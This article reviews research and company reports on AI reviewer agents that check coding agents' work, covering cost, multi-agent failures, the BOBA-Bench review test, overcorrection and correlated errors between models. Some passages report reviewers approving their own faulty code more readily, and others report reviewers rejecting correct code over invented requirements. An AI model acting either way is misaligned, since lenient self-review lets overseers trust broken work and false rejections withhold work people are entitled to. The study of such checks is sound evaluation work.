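The most expensive review design on Terminal-Bench added 25% to the cost, which would pay for a second attempt on a quarter of the tasks. If the harness picked those tasks at random and a perfect judge chose the better attempt, a worker that succeeds 55% of the time would gain at most 0.25 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 6.2 percentage points. The gain would be smaller if some tasks were much harder than others, since a second attempt at a very hard task usually fails too. The four review designs gained 5.9 to 9.5 points without a perfect judge, so at this small budget a reviewer looks at least as good as random retries.

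The harness could do better by retrying only the attempts that look wrong, but unless the task comes with good tests, it would need a reviewer to identify them.

Repeated attempts do well when solutions are easy to check. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) used 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Many independent attempts solved more problems than agents working step by step did for the same cost or number of model calls. Contest problems are self-contained and have tests that decide whether a solution is right. A change to a large repository usually has neither advantage, and an agent also has to explore the code before attempting the change.

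According to *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), adding more single-agent attempts and choosing the best soon stops improving the result, while running several small teams and keeping the best result works better with the same total number of agents. The expected best result depends on the average quality of the attempts and how much they vary. Each team attempt uses more agents, which leaves fewer attempts, but the first few extra attempts bring the largest gains. By the same logic, a system could review several attempts and keep the best. The finding concerns collaborating teams in general, though, so it isn't direct evidence about a worker and its reviewer.

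Letting one agent run for longer is a less promising use of the money. *BeyondSWE* (2026) found that coding agents' results improved with token use at first, then levelled off or declined. In many of the longest runs, agents explored repeatedly and tried repairs that didn't work. Hard tasks may partly explain this pattern, since they make agents run longer and fail more often whatever the budget.

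Checking can be wasteful too. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a system that generates several possible next actions as the agent works and has a verifier choose one. In a preliminary study on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 76.0% when the system did this at every step, at 2.32 times the baseline cost. When the system checked only 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. This kind of check differs from a review gate at the end, but the test was large, and checking the other 96% of steps did not increase the share of tasks solved.

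### Why do larger teams of agents often do worse?

The results above seem to conflict with a better-known study by researchers at Google and MIT. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and maximum total number of steps, so the members of a team had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone.

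On SWE-bench Verified, all four kinds of team scored below the single agent, by 2 to 15% of its score. On Terminal-Bench, a team whose members worked separately scored 2% higher than the single agent, and a team with a coordinator that checks the members' work scored 19% lower. Each comparison used 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five percentage points. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study were well above that level before review, and they still improved with it.

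Kim and colleagues tested teams that split up a job, while Zhang and colleagues tested adding a reviewer. When a team splits up a job, its members have to pass information to each other, and each has fewer steps for its own part. In one Minecraft planning task that a single agent solves in three moves, Kim's team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. A review gate leaves the worker with the whole task and its full conversation, and adds one handover at the end. Zhang and colleagues gave the reviewer steps in addition to the worker's, so their study doesn't test what happens when a reviewer takes steps away from the worker.

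Teams do much better on work that can be split up, such as financial analysis, where agents can research different sources in parallel. In the same study, a coordinated team scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams without a central check and 4.4 in teams with one. These factors estimate, from the agents' logs, the extra work caused by coordination failures, so they are not strong evidence for review gates. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, the coordinator meant to contain errors was associated with a much lower score.

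Broader comparisons of teams and single agents have reached similar conclusions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and concluded that their gains over single agents are often minimal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that a single agent with the same tools and retrieved information often matches a team at a much lower cost. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens.

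Cemri and colleagues also examined why the teams failed. In one breakdown of their results, quoted in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of failures came from poor specification or system design and 37% from misunderstandings between agents. The remaining fifth involved checking the work or deciding when to stop, for example when an agent applied the wrong acceptance criteria or ended the work too early. A worker with one reviewer avoids many of the misunderstandings because the two agents communicate so little, but poor specifications and bad checks can still cause failures.

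### What do companies report?

Companies that run review agents on their own code have far more data than any of these experiments produced, but they mostly report what the reviewer did and rarely what would have happened without it.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a blocking gate in use at an internet infrastructure company. Up to seven specialised reviewers examine each proposed change. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates and doubtful findings, and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. In its first 30 days, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and produced 159,103 findings, at an average cost of $1.19 per review. Most changes were reviewed more than once, so the cost per change was about $3.25.

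Engineers at Cloudflare can override the system with a comment, and they did so on only 0.6% of changes. The system leans heavily towards approval, and a single warning doesn't stop a merge, so overrides could be rare because it blocks few changes, even if many of those blocks are wrong. Engineers may also find it quicker to satisfy a mistaken reviewer than to argue. Working out the false-rejection rate would require knowing how many changes the system blocked and how many of those were actually faulty.

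The findings have a similar problem, since Cloudflare counts them without saying how many were real. (The report also states that the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, although its own figures give almost 9% for the code quality reviewer.)

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced its team of review agents, and 54% did afterwards. The agents' review is advisory, because a human still has to approve the change. More comments don't necessarily mean fewer bugs, and the two periods differ in other ways. Anthropic says that its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year and that many changes were getting only a quick skim, so the 16% may partly reflect overworked human reviewers. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but findings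 that nobody marked are counted as correct.

Anthropic also describes a one-line change that would have broken logins to a production service. The agents flagged it, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Like the date task, this example shows that such catches happen. InfoQ (2026) quotes the AI researcher Nir Zabari complaining that the announcement doesn't explain why the system is better than other tools.

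In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that examines every pull request at OpenAI. They tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely on its own. The code was changed after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people.

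These figures come closer to measuring an outcome than a count of findings does, because somebody thought the comments were worth acting on. But a change made in response to a comment may fix a bug, make no difference, or break something. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix. That is the right thing to measure, but they give no figures and no comparison group. A company could get a much better answer by switching the reviewer off for a random share of low-risk changes and comparing how many later fixes each group needs.

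One controlled test used problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems again, even with a small fraction of the tokens that the writing agent had used. This supports the idea that checking code can take fewer tokens than writing it. However, the test covers only bugs that a similar reviewer had already caught, so it is probably easier than real review.

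The software monitoring company Datadog avoided this last difficulty by running Codex on old pull requests that had passed human review and later contributed to incidents. According to a customer story published by OpenAI, Datadog's engineers judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of the incidents they examined. These were real errors that human reviewers had missed, which makes the replay more informative than most company figures. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they judged the comments, which made useful warnings easier to recognise. The replay also covered only changes that had contributed to incidents, so it doesn't show how often the same reviewer would have objected to harmless ones.

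## Can a model tell wrong code from right code?

Zhang and colleagues graded finished code, so their results don't show how often the reviewer's verdicts were right. Measuring that requires code that researchers already know is right or wrong. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model trained to criticise code, caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A newer experiment uses mistakes that coding agents made during ordinary work.

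### A benchmark made from project histories

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces BOBA-Bench, a benchmark drawn from 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta searched each project's history for stretches in which the developers changed both the code and its tests, and kept those where the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. A language model then wrote a specification from the new tests, without seeing the developers' solution. The agent being tested receives the specification but never sees the tests.

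The benchmark has 280 chains, each made up of 20 of these requests in a row. An agent handles each request in a new conversation, building on the code it wrote for earlier requests in the chain. The projects are small, but in the median request, the developers changed 73 lines across three files, and the specification is about 500 words long.

A model wrote the specifications, so some failures could be due to flawed specifications. Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families check each specification against the hidden tests, and kept it only if all three accepted the same text. The developers' own code also had to pass every hidden test. Even so, two models that tried the requests beforehand failed to solve a fifth of them in 16 attempts.

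For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. Each implementation either failed the hidden tests for its request or broke something that had worked before. They paired each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

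Each reviewer worked in a fresh container with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes for running commands. It could write and run its own tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining. Every request appeared once with wrong code and once with correct code, so a reviewer could not score well just by guessing which requests were hard.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs told apart |
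|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
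| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |

A reviewer tells a pair apart if it rejects the wrong version and accepts the correct one. None of the ten did this for even a fifth of the pairs. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. (GLM-5.3-Flash has a negative J because some of its reviews ended without a decision, which counts against it. It still rejected wrong code more often than correct code.)

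GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong code, but it rejected correct code almost as often. Its rates imply that it gave the correct and wrong versions the same verdict in about 84% of pairs. It judged both versions correctly in 8.6% of pairs and got both wrong in about 7.4%, so its verdict depended mostly on the request and hardly at all on the code. Claude Opus 5.5 judged both versions correctly in 18.8% of pairs and got both wrong in only about 3.6%, so its rejections were informative but rare.

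Even those rejections would be less reliable in normal use, where less of the code is wrong. Half the code in this experiment was wrong, but in the benchmark's main runs, agents introduced a new failure on only 8.6% of requests. At that error rate, Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about 9% of submissions, and nearly four in five of the rejected submissions would be correct. Discarding every rejected submission would lower the share of wrong code from 8.6% to 7.3%. GPT-6 Astra would reject 58% of submissions, and 8.4% of the code it accepted would still be wrong.

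The GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, although they weren't told it was theirs. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52% of other models', and rejected only 14 to 34% of their own correct code, compared with 45 to 61% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. Since the GPT models were more lenient with both right and wrong code, replacing one of them with an outside reviewer would catch more errors but also cause many more false rejections.

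### Did the reviewers have a fair chance?

Some of the errors were hard to see from the request alone. In one chain, GPT-5.6 worked on a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators (labels that attach extra behaviour to a function), each able to register a command by itself, and GPT-5.6 implemented them correctly. Request 9 was to make the three work together on one function, with no mention of using them alone. In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 found the decorators in the project's history, concluded that nobody could be relying on them yet, and redesigned them. The combined form worked, but two of the tests for request 8 now failed.

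A reviewer who tried everything in request 9 would see it all work. In 24% of failures in the benchmark's main runs, the code likewise passed the new tests but broke earlier behaviour. A reviewer could find such an error by comparing the change with the old code, but it would first have to suspect that the old behaviour mattered. In the other 76% of failures, the code failed at least one test of the request itself.

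The hidden tests may also be unfair. Cuadron and Gupta had a model rerun the failures that looked doubtful, and it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures in the main runs, about 17%, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A reviewer who accepts such code has arguably made no mistake. The paper doesn't report the share of these failures in the review sample, but if it was the same, removing them would raise Claude Opus 5.5's catch rate from 23% to at most 28%.

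The reviewers failed because their tests rarely distinguished wrong code from correct code. Depending on the reviewer, only 2 to 13% of its usable test suites failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one. The tests ran and exercised the implementation in 94 to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changes no rate by more than two points, so reading the code without running it doesn't explain the failures.

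In a separate trial, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56% of those test suites. A test can be as wrong as a model's opinion of the code if the same model decides what the right output should be.

### Overcorrection

Rejecting correct code is known as overcorrection. Jin and Chen (2026) studied it in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 short Python tasks from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task came with a correct program and one with a small fault, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Five models judged, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement.

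Jin and Chen used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, with J calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct code rejected, yes/no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | J, yes/no only | J, with explanation and fix |
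|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The longest prompt made all five models stricter, so they accepted less faulty code. But J also fell, because the rejection rate rose more for correct programs than for faulty ones. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs with the longest prompt, up from 184, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

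The second prompt had less consistent effects. On HumanEval, Mistral Small rejected correct code slightly less often when it had to explain its verdict, but accepted faulty code twice as often.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave in 4,190 false rejections, which may help explain why asking for more made the judgement worse. In 48% of cases, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it reported a mistake at a boundary that the code handled correctly, and in 12% it misread the requirement. The models usually wrote that working code would fail, and rarely objected to its style or speed.

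Jin and Chen think that asking a model to explain and repair code pushes it to find something to explain and repair. The order of the steps probably matters too. Their longest prompt asks for a yes or no verdict first, and for reasons and a fix only after a no. Unless the model reasons privately beforehand, it gives its verdict before writing the explanation, so the explanation can't improve the verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence against careful analysis before a verdict. Jin and Chen also cite earlier work in which models judged code better when they analysed it step by step and decided at the end.

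The exact rates are not very stable. In a second set of results with the same prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 36% in the first. The models are also fairly old and may have seen these public tasks in training. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it appears in all five models on HumanEval.

Running the code against good tests removed most false rejections. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or introduced a failure. The average false rejection rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but the models accepted faulty code slightly more often.

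The test setup guaranteed part of this improvement, because the correct programs were certain to pass the benchmark's own tests. Reviewers of new code seldom have tests that good.

### How can weak verdicts lead to better code?

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose reviewers raised the accuracy of finished work. Revision partly explains the conflict, because their workers revised rejected code and a low J matters less when a gate allows revision.

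The formula for a single review shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose the worker fails 44.9% of the time, as on Terminal-Bench, and that when code is sent back, it repairs 40% of the wrong code and breaks 1.5% of the correct code. With GPT-6 Astra's verdicts from BOBA-Bench, the failure rate would fall to 34.7%, despite a J of 0.01. With Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts, it would fall only to 40.8%, because that model sends so little code back.

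That can't be the full explanation. With the same numbers, a forced self-check that sends everything back would reduce failures to 27.8%, but the best one in Zhang and colleagues' study only reduced them to about 39%. Their workers evidently repaired far fewer errors when nobody told them what was wrong.

A reviewer whose verdicts and findings contained no information would amount to a self-check on a random share of the submissions. It could not do better than the same self-check on all of them, as long as the self-check helps on average. Three of the four review designs did do better on Terminal-Bench, so their reviews probably contained useful information. (On SWE-bench Verified the best review and the best self-check were nearly level, so this argument has little force there.)

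The useful information in a review was probably its list of findings rather than its verdict. The best self-check on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points. If it broke 1.5% of correct submissions, it must have repaired about 15% of the wrong ones. At that repair rate, even a perfect verdict sent back without details would have gained only about 6.8 points, and the best review design gained 9.5. The findings must have helped workers repair more of their errors, unless the self-check was breaking more than 6% of correct submissions.

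A finding also gives the worker something to test, such as the failing log line in the date task. Jin and Chen found that when models rightly rejected a faulty program, they described the symptom correctly in 91 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task collection, but put the fault in the right category in only 38 to 75%.

Those lower figures may understate the model's ability to diagnose faults. In one example, a program that counts digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that exact condition, but its answer counted as a misdiagnosis because it labeled the fault as missing logic instead of a wrong value, which was the benchmark's label. A worker could have fixed the program from that explanation.

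This explanation has the best support of the candidates, and Cuadron and Gupta also found that workers repaired more when they learned which tests had failed. But none of these studies tested it directly by giving workers the same reviews with and without the findings.

The reviewers in BOBA-Bench and in the study by Zhang and colleagues could run code and nearly always did, but they may have chosen to run different things. Zhang and colleagues told their reviewers to test every requirement. Cuadron and Gupta do not print the review prompt they used in BOBA-Bench, so we can only guess at the effect of the instructions.

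Errors that survive testing may be harder for reviewers to catch. Agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, and 59% of the submissions that failed their own request's hidden tests followed a passing run. The remaining errors may be the subtle ones, as Knight and Leveson suspected of human programmers. Yet the faults in the date and COBOL tasks had also survived the worker's tests, and a reviewer found both. If surviving a test made errors harder to catch, reviewers should have caught a larger share of the errors that did not follow a passing run. Cuadron and Gupta do not report that comparison, so this explanation is also a guess.

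In the standard design of Zhang and colleagues, the worker is free to dismiss a bad finding. Cuadron and Gupta tested a similar setup by randomly telling workers that correct submissions had failed verification. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra received 4,438 of these false alarms and resubmitted their code unchanged only about 1% of the time. In 97 to 98% of cases they changed the code and it still passed, and in 1.4 to 1.7% they broke it.

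These workers hardly ever dismissed a false alarm, but their needless changes rarely did damage. The alarms named no fault, so the workers had no specific claim to check and reject. Workers might more readily dismiss a false alarm that names a fault, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their workers did.

The protection is also weaker when the worker's earlier reasoning is no longer in its context. When Cuadron and Gupta sent the false alarms in a fresh conversation, workers broke something in 3.5 to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model and how often the alarms came.

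How well a model can tell wrong code from right code seems to depend on the task. GPT-4o scored a J of 0.71 on short HumanEval functions without running any code, while much newer models scored at most 0.15 on BOBA-Bench, even with a working copy of the project. The two experiments differ in the length of the code, the kind of error and the age of the tasks, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap. Terminal-Bench tasks may be easier to review than changes inside a library, because a reviewer can often run the finished product on a new input and compare the result with the request. Nobody has measured the J of Qwen3.7-Plus, the reviewer that Zhang and colleagues used, on either kind of task.

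Whether a gate helps also depends on how often the worker fails. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks on which their workers failed 29 to 45% of the time. With GPT-6 Astra's verdicts and a repair rate of 40%, a gate at the Terminal-Bench failure rate would do net harm only if workers broke at least a third of the correct code they revised. At BOBA-Bench's failure rate of 8.6%, it would do net harm once they broke about 4%, which is within the range Cuadron and Gupta measured for workers in fresh conversations.

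## Do reviewer and worker miss the same errors?

A reviewer that misses 40% of errors on average will let through much more wrong code if the errors it misses are the ones the worker tends to make. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a reason to expect this overlap with language models. It argues that a worker and a reviewer from the same model family share an architecture, training data and a reward signal, which makes them "two samples from the same prior". On this view, the chance that both agents miss an error is close to the chance that a single agent would, so the reviewer adds almost nothing.

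There is good evidence that models' errors overlap. It is much less clear that they overlap so much that a second look is useless.

### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (they are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared agent teams). They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

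On HELM, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A team that buys its reviewer from another company can't be sure that the model is very different.

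The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. On HELM, two models each one standard deviation above the average accuracy agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy mattered less than a shared company or base architecture. Higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8.

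Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues' summary, Goel's team used a measure that accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, and found that overlap affects models that act as judges. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a reviewer may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

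Some of the measured overlap may have little to do with training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and exam writers often include one that matches a common mistake, so two unrelated people who both miss a question would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong, which would make the most accurate models look especially alike. Both effects make random guessing too low a baseline.

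### From wrong answers to missed bugs

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. How many errors a gate catches also depends on how often both are wrong on the same question, which the figure doesn't measure.

Suppose a reviewer solves each task itself and accepts the worker's answer only if the two match. Suppose also that it fails on half the tasks that the worker fails, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then accept 30% of the worker's errors and reject 70%. With agreement at 33%, it would accept 17%. So overlap nearly doubles the errors that escape, but a 70% catch rate would still beat all ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench. (Such a reviewer would also reject correct work whenever its own answer was wrong.)

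Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The overrating was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. This suggests that giving a strong worker a weaker reviewer is risky.

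Code differs from multiple-choice questions in ways that could make the overlap smaller or larger. A program can be wrong in far more than four ways, so two models will less often write the same faulty program. A reviewer that runs the code can also find a mistake that it would have made itself. But a reviewer can miss a bug that it would never have written. In the date task, a reviewer that never tried a line with the date first would have approved the faulty pattern, whatever pattern it would have written itself.

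Direct evidence on code is hard to interpret. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly measured whether generated programs are correct, how good the code is and how much the programs differ in form. Programs that differ in form can still fail on the same inputs.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) seems more encouraging. It analyses 86,726 errors that seven models made in four programming languages, and reports that error patterns differ substantially between models. If models make different errors, a second model should catch some of the first one's. However, the study covers only programs that failed to compile or crashed, not programs that ran and gave a wrong result. A worker that runs its own code will probably fix most such errors before a reviewer sees the change. Knight and Leveson suspected something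 similar of human programmers.

Two other papers suggest where the surviving errors might be. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), models judged 100 programs in COBOL, a language still common in banking, with deliberate faults that human experts had confirmed. The models repeatedly missed faults that depended on several distant lines, such as when one part of the program changes a value that another part uses. Errors might also come from the task description. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that when separately generated programs keep failing in the same place, agents may have trouble interpreting that part of the specification consistently. A reviewer that reads the same text might have the same trouble, even if it shares nothing else with the worker.

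### Does a fresh context help?

The simplest remedy is to have the same model review the code without the conversation in which it wrote it. This idea is a response to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), which found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback tended to make it worse. A model might fail at this because it can't recognise the error, or because it can but doesn't look for errors in its own text.

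In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting it when the statement was its own. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for 14 models that don't reason at length before answering.

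| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Same, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial one-step questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of corrections that models no longer make when the same error is in their own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5%. The models could fix many of these errors, since adding a single word was often enough to make them do it.

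Training data seems to be the main cause. In the ordinary training collections that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no word that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". These words are common in collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Further training on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%.

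This is good evidence that a model can miss an error because of where it appears in the conversation. But a fresh context would probably help today's coding agents less than this result suggests. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, and current coding agents mostly run on them. Tsui also tested mathematics, logic and factual questions, not code.

A coding worker's situation also differs somewhat from that of the models in this test. It reads its code back from files and sees the results of commands, and a forced self-check interrupts it with a new message. Tsui's experiment always changed the error's apparent author and its position in the conversation together, so it can't show which mattered. If position matters a lot, a forced self-check may provide much of the benefit of a reviewer without a second agent.

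Attributing a model's error to someone else does little if the model can't recognise the error at all. Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and question set. Larger models might do better, but these figures are a useful check on the 64.5%, which comes from errors that Tsui inserted.

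*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared fresh and old contexts on material closer to code review. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, each of a different type, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song tested ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions of each, and scored the sessions by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only when a reviewer finds many of the planted errors and raises few other complaints.

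Claude scored 28.6 when it reviewed the work in a fresh session and 27.1 when it did so in the conversation that had produced the work, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The fresh session also left out the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. A second review in the old conversation scored 21.7, significantly worse than a fresh review. A fresh review and one in the old conversation found about as many errors in common as two reviews of the same kind did, so removing the conversation hardly changed which errors Claude noticed.

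In two of Zhang and colleagues' four designs, the reviewer saw the full log of the worker's session. If the worker's reasoning misleads a reviewer, those two designs should do worse. On Terminal-Bench they did better, with gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 when reviewers saw only the task and the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the gains were 6.1 and 3.9 points with the log, and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. For the visual and interactive programs, the human raters preferred the work reviewed without the log.

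Hiding the worker's reasoning isn't always an advantage. Reviews that included the log cost 29 to 43% more, and Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving it out by default. Every reviewer in this study started in a new session and was a different model from the worker, so the comparison doesn't test how the worker's own model would do if it reviewed the code in its original conversation.

### Does a different model help?

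*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's in a separate call. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program. That program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

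| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong drafts without running any code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second copy of a model adds almost nothing. The second copy's output often differs from the first's, even though both may well be samples from the same prior.

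Claude fixed five more of those drafts than GPT-5.5 did. Claude was also the better programmer, so it may have fixed more because of its ability rather than because it misses different errors. If missing different errors were what mattered, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of Claude's ten wrong drafts than Claude did, but each fixed three, and ten drafts are too few to settle the question.

Since the reviewer returned a complete program, it could also ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. Claude working alone solved 106 problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 104 at $0.44 each, so anyone with access to both models would have done better to let Claude write the code without a review.

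In the last row's pairing, GPT-5.5 broke 13 correct programs and repaired three wrong ones. This agrees with the earlier caution, based on the multiple-choice judges, about pairing weak reviewers with strong workers. The setup probably made the damage worse. The prompt asked for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which encourages rewriting, and the reviewer couldn't run its new version to check that it still worked. Xiang and colleagues also cite a code repair study by Olausson and colleagues (2023), in which the gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts.

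Song's experiment comes closer to measuring which errors each reviewer misses. It included reviews by GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, a statistically significant difference.

Claude's first review found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 35 of those 56 (63%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). If the two models' misses were unrelated, both rates would be about 43%. GPT-5.4 was therefore weaker on the errors that a second reviewer was needed to catch, though it still found more of them than a second Claude review, which found only 8 of the 94.

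That second Claude review was also a poor one. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, while GPT-5.4 found 64 in its first round. GPT-5.4 therefore added more partly because it found more errors overall. Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where no session had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap that could easily be due to chance. We can't tell from the experiment whether GPT-5.4 helped because it differed from Claude or because it was a better reviewer.

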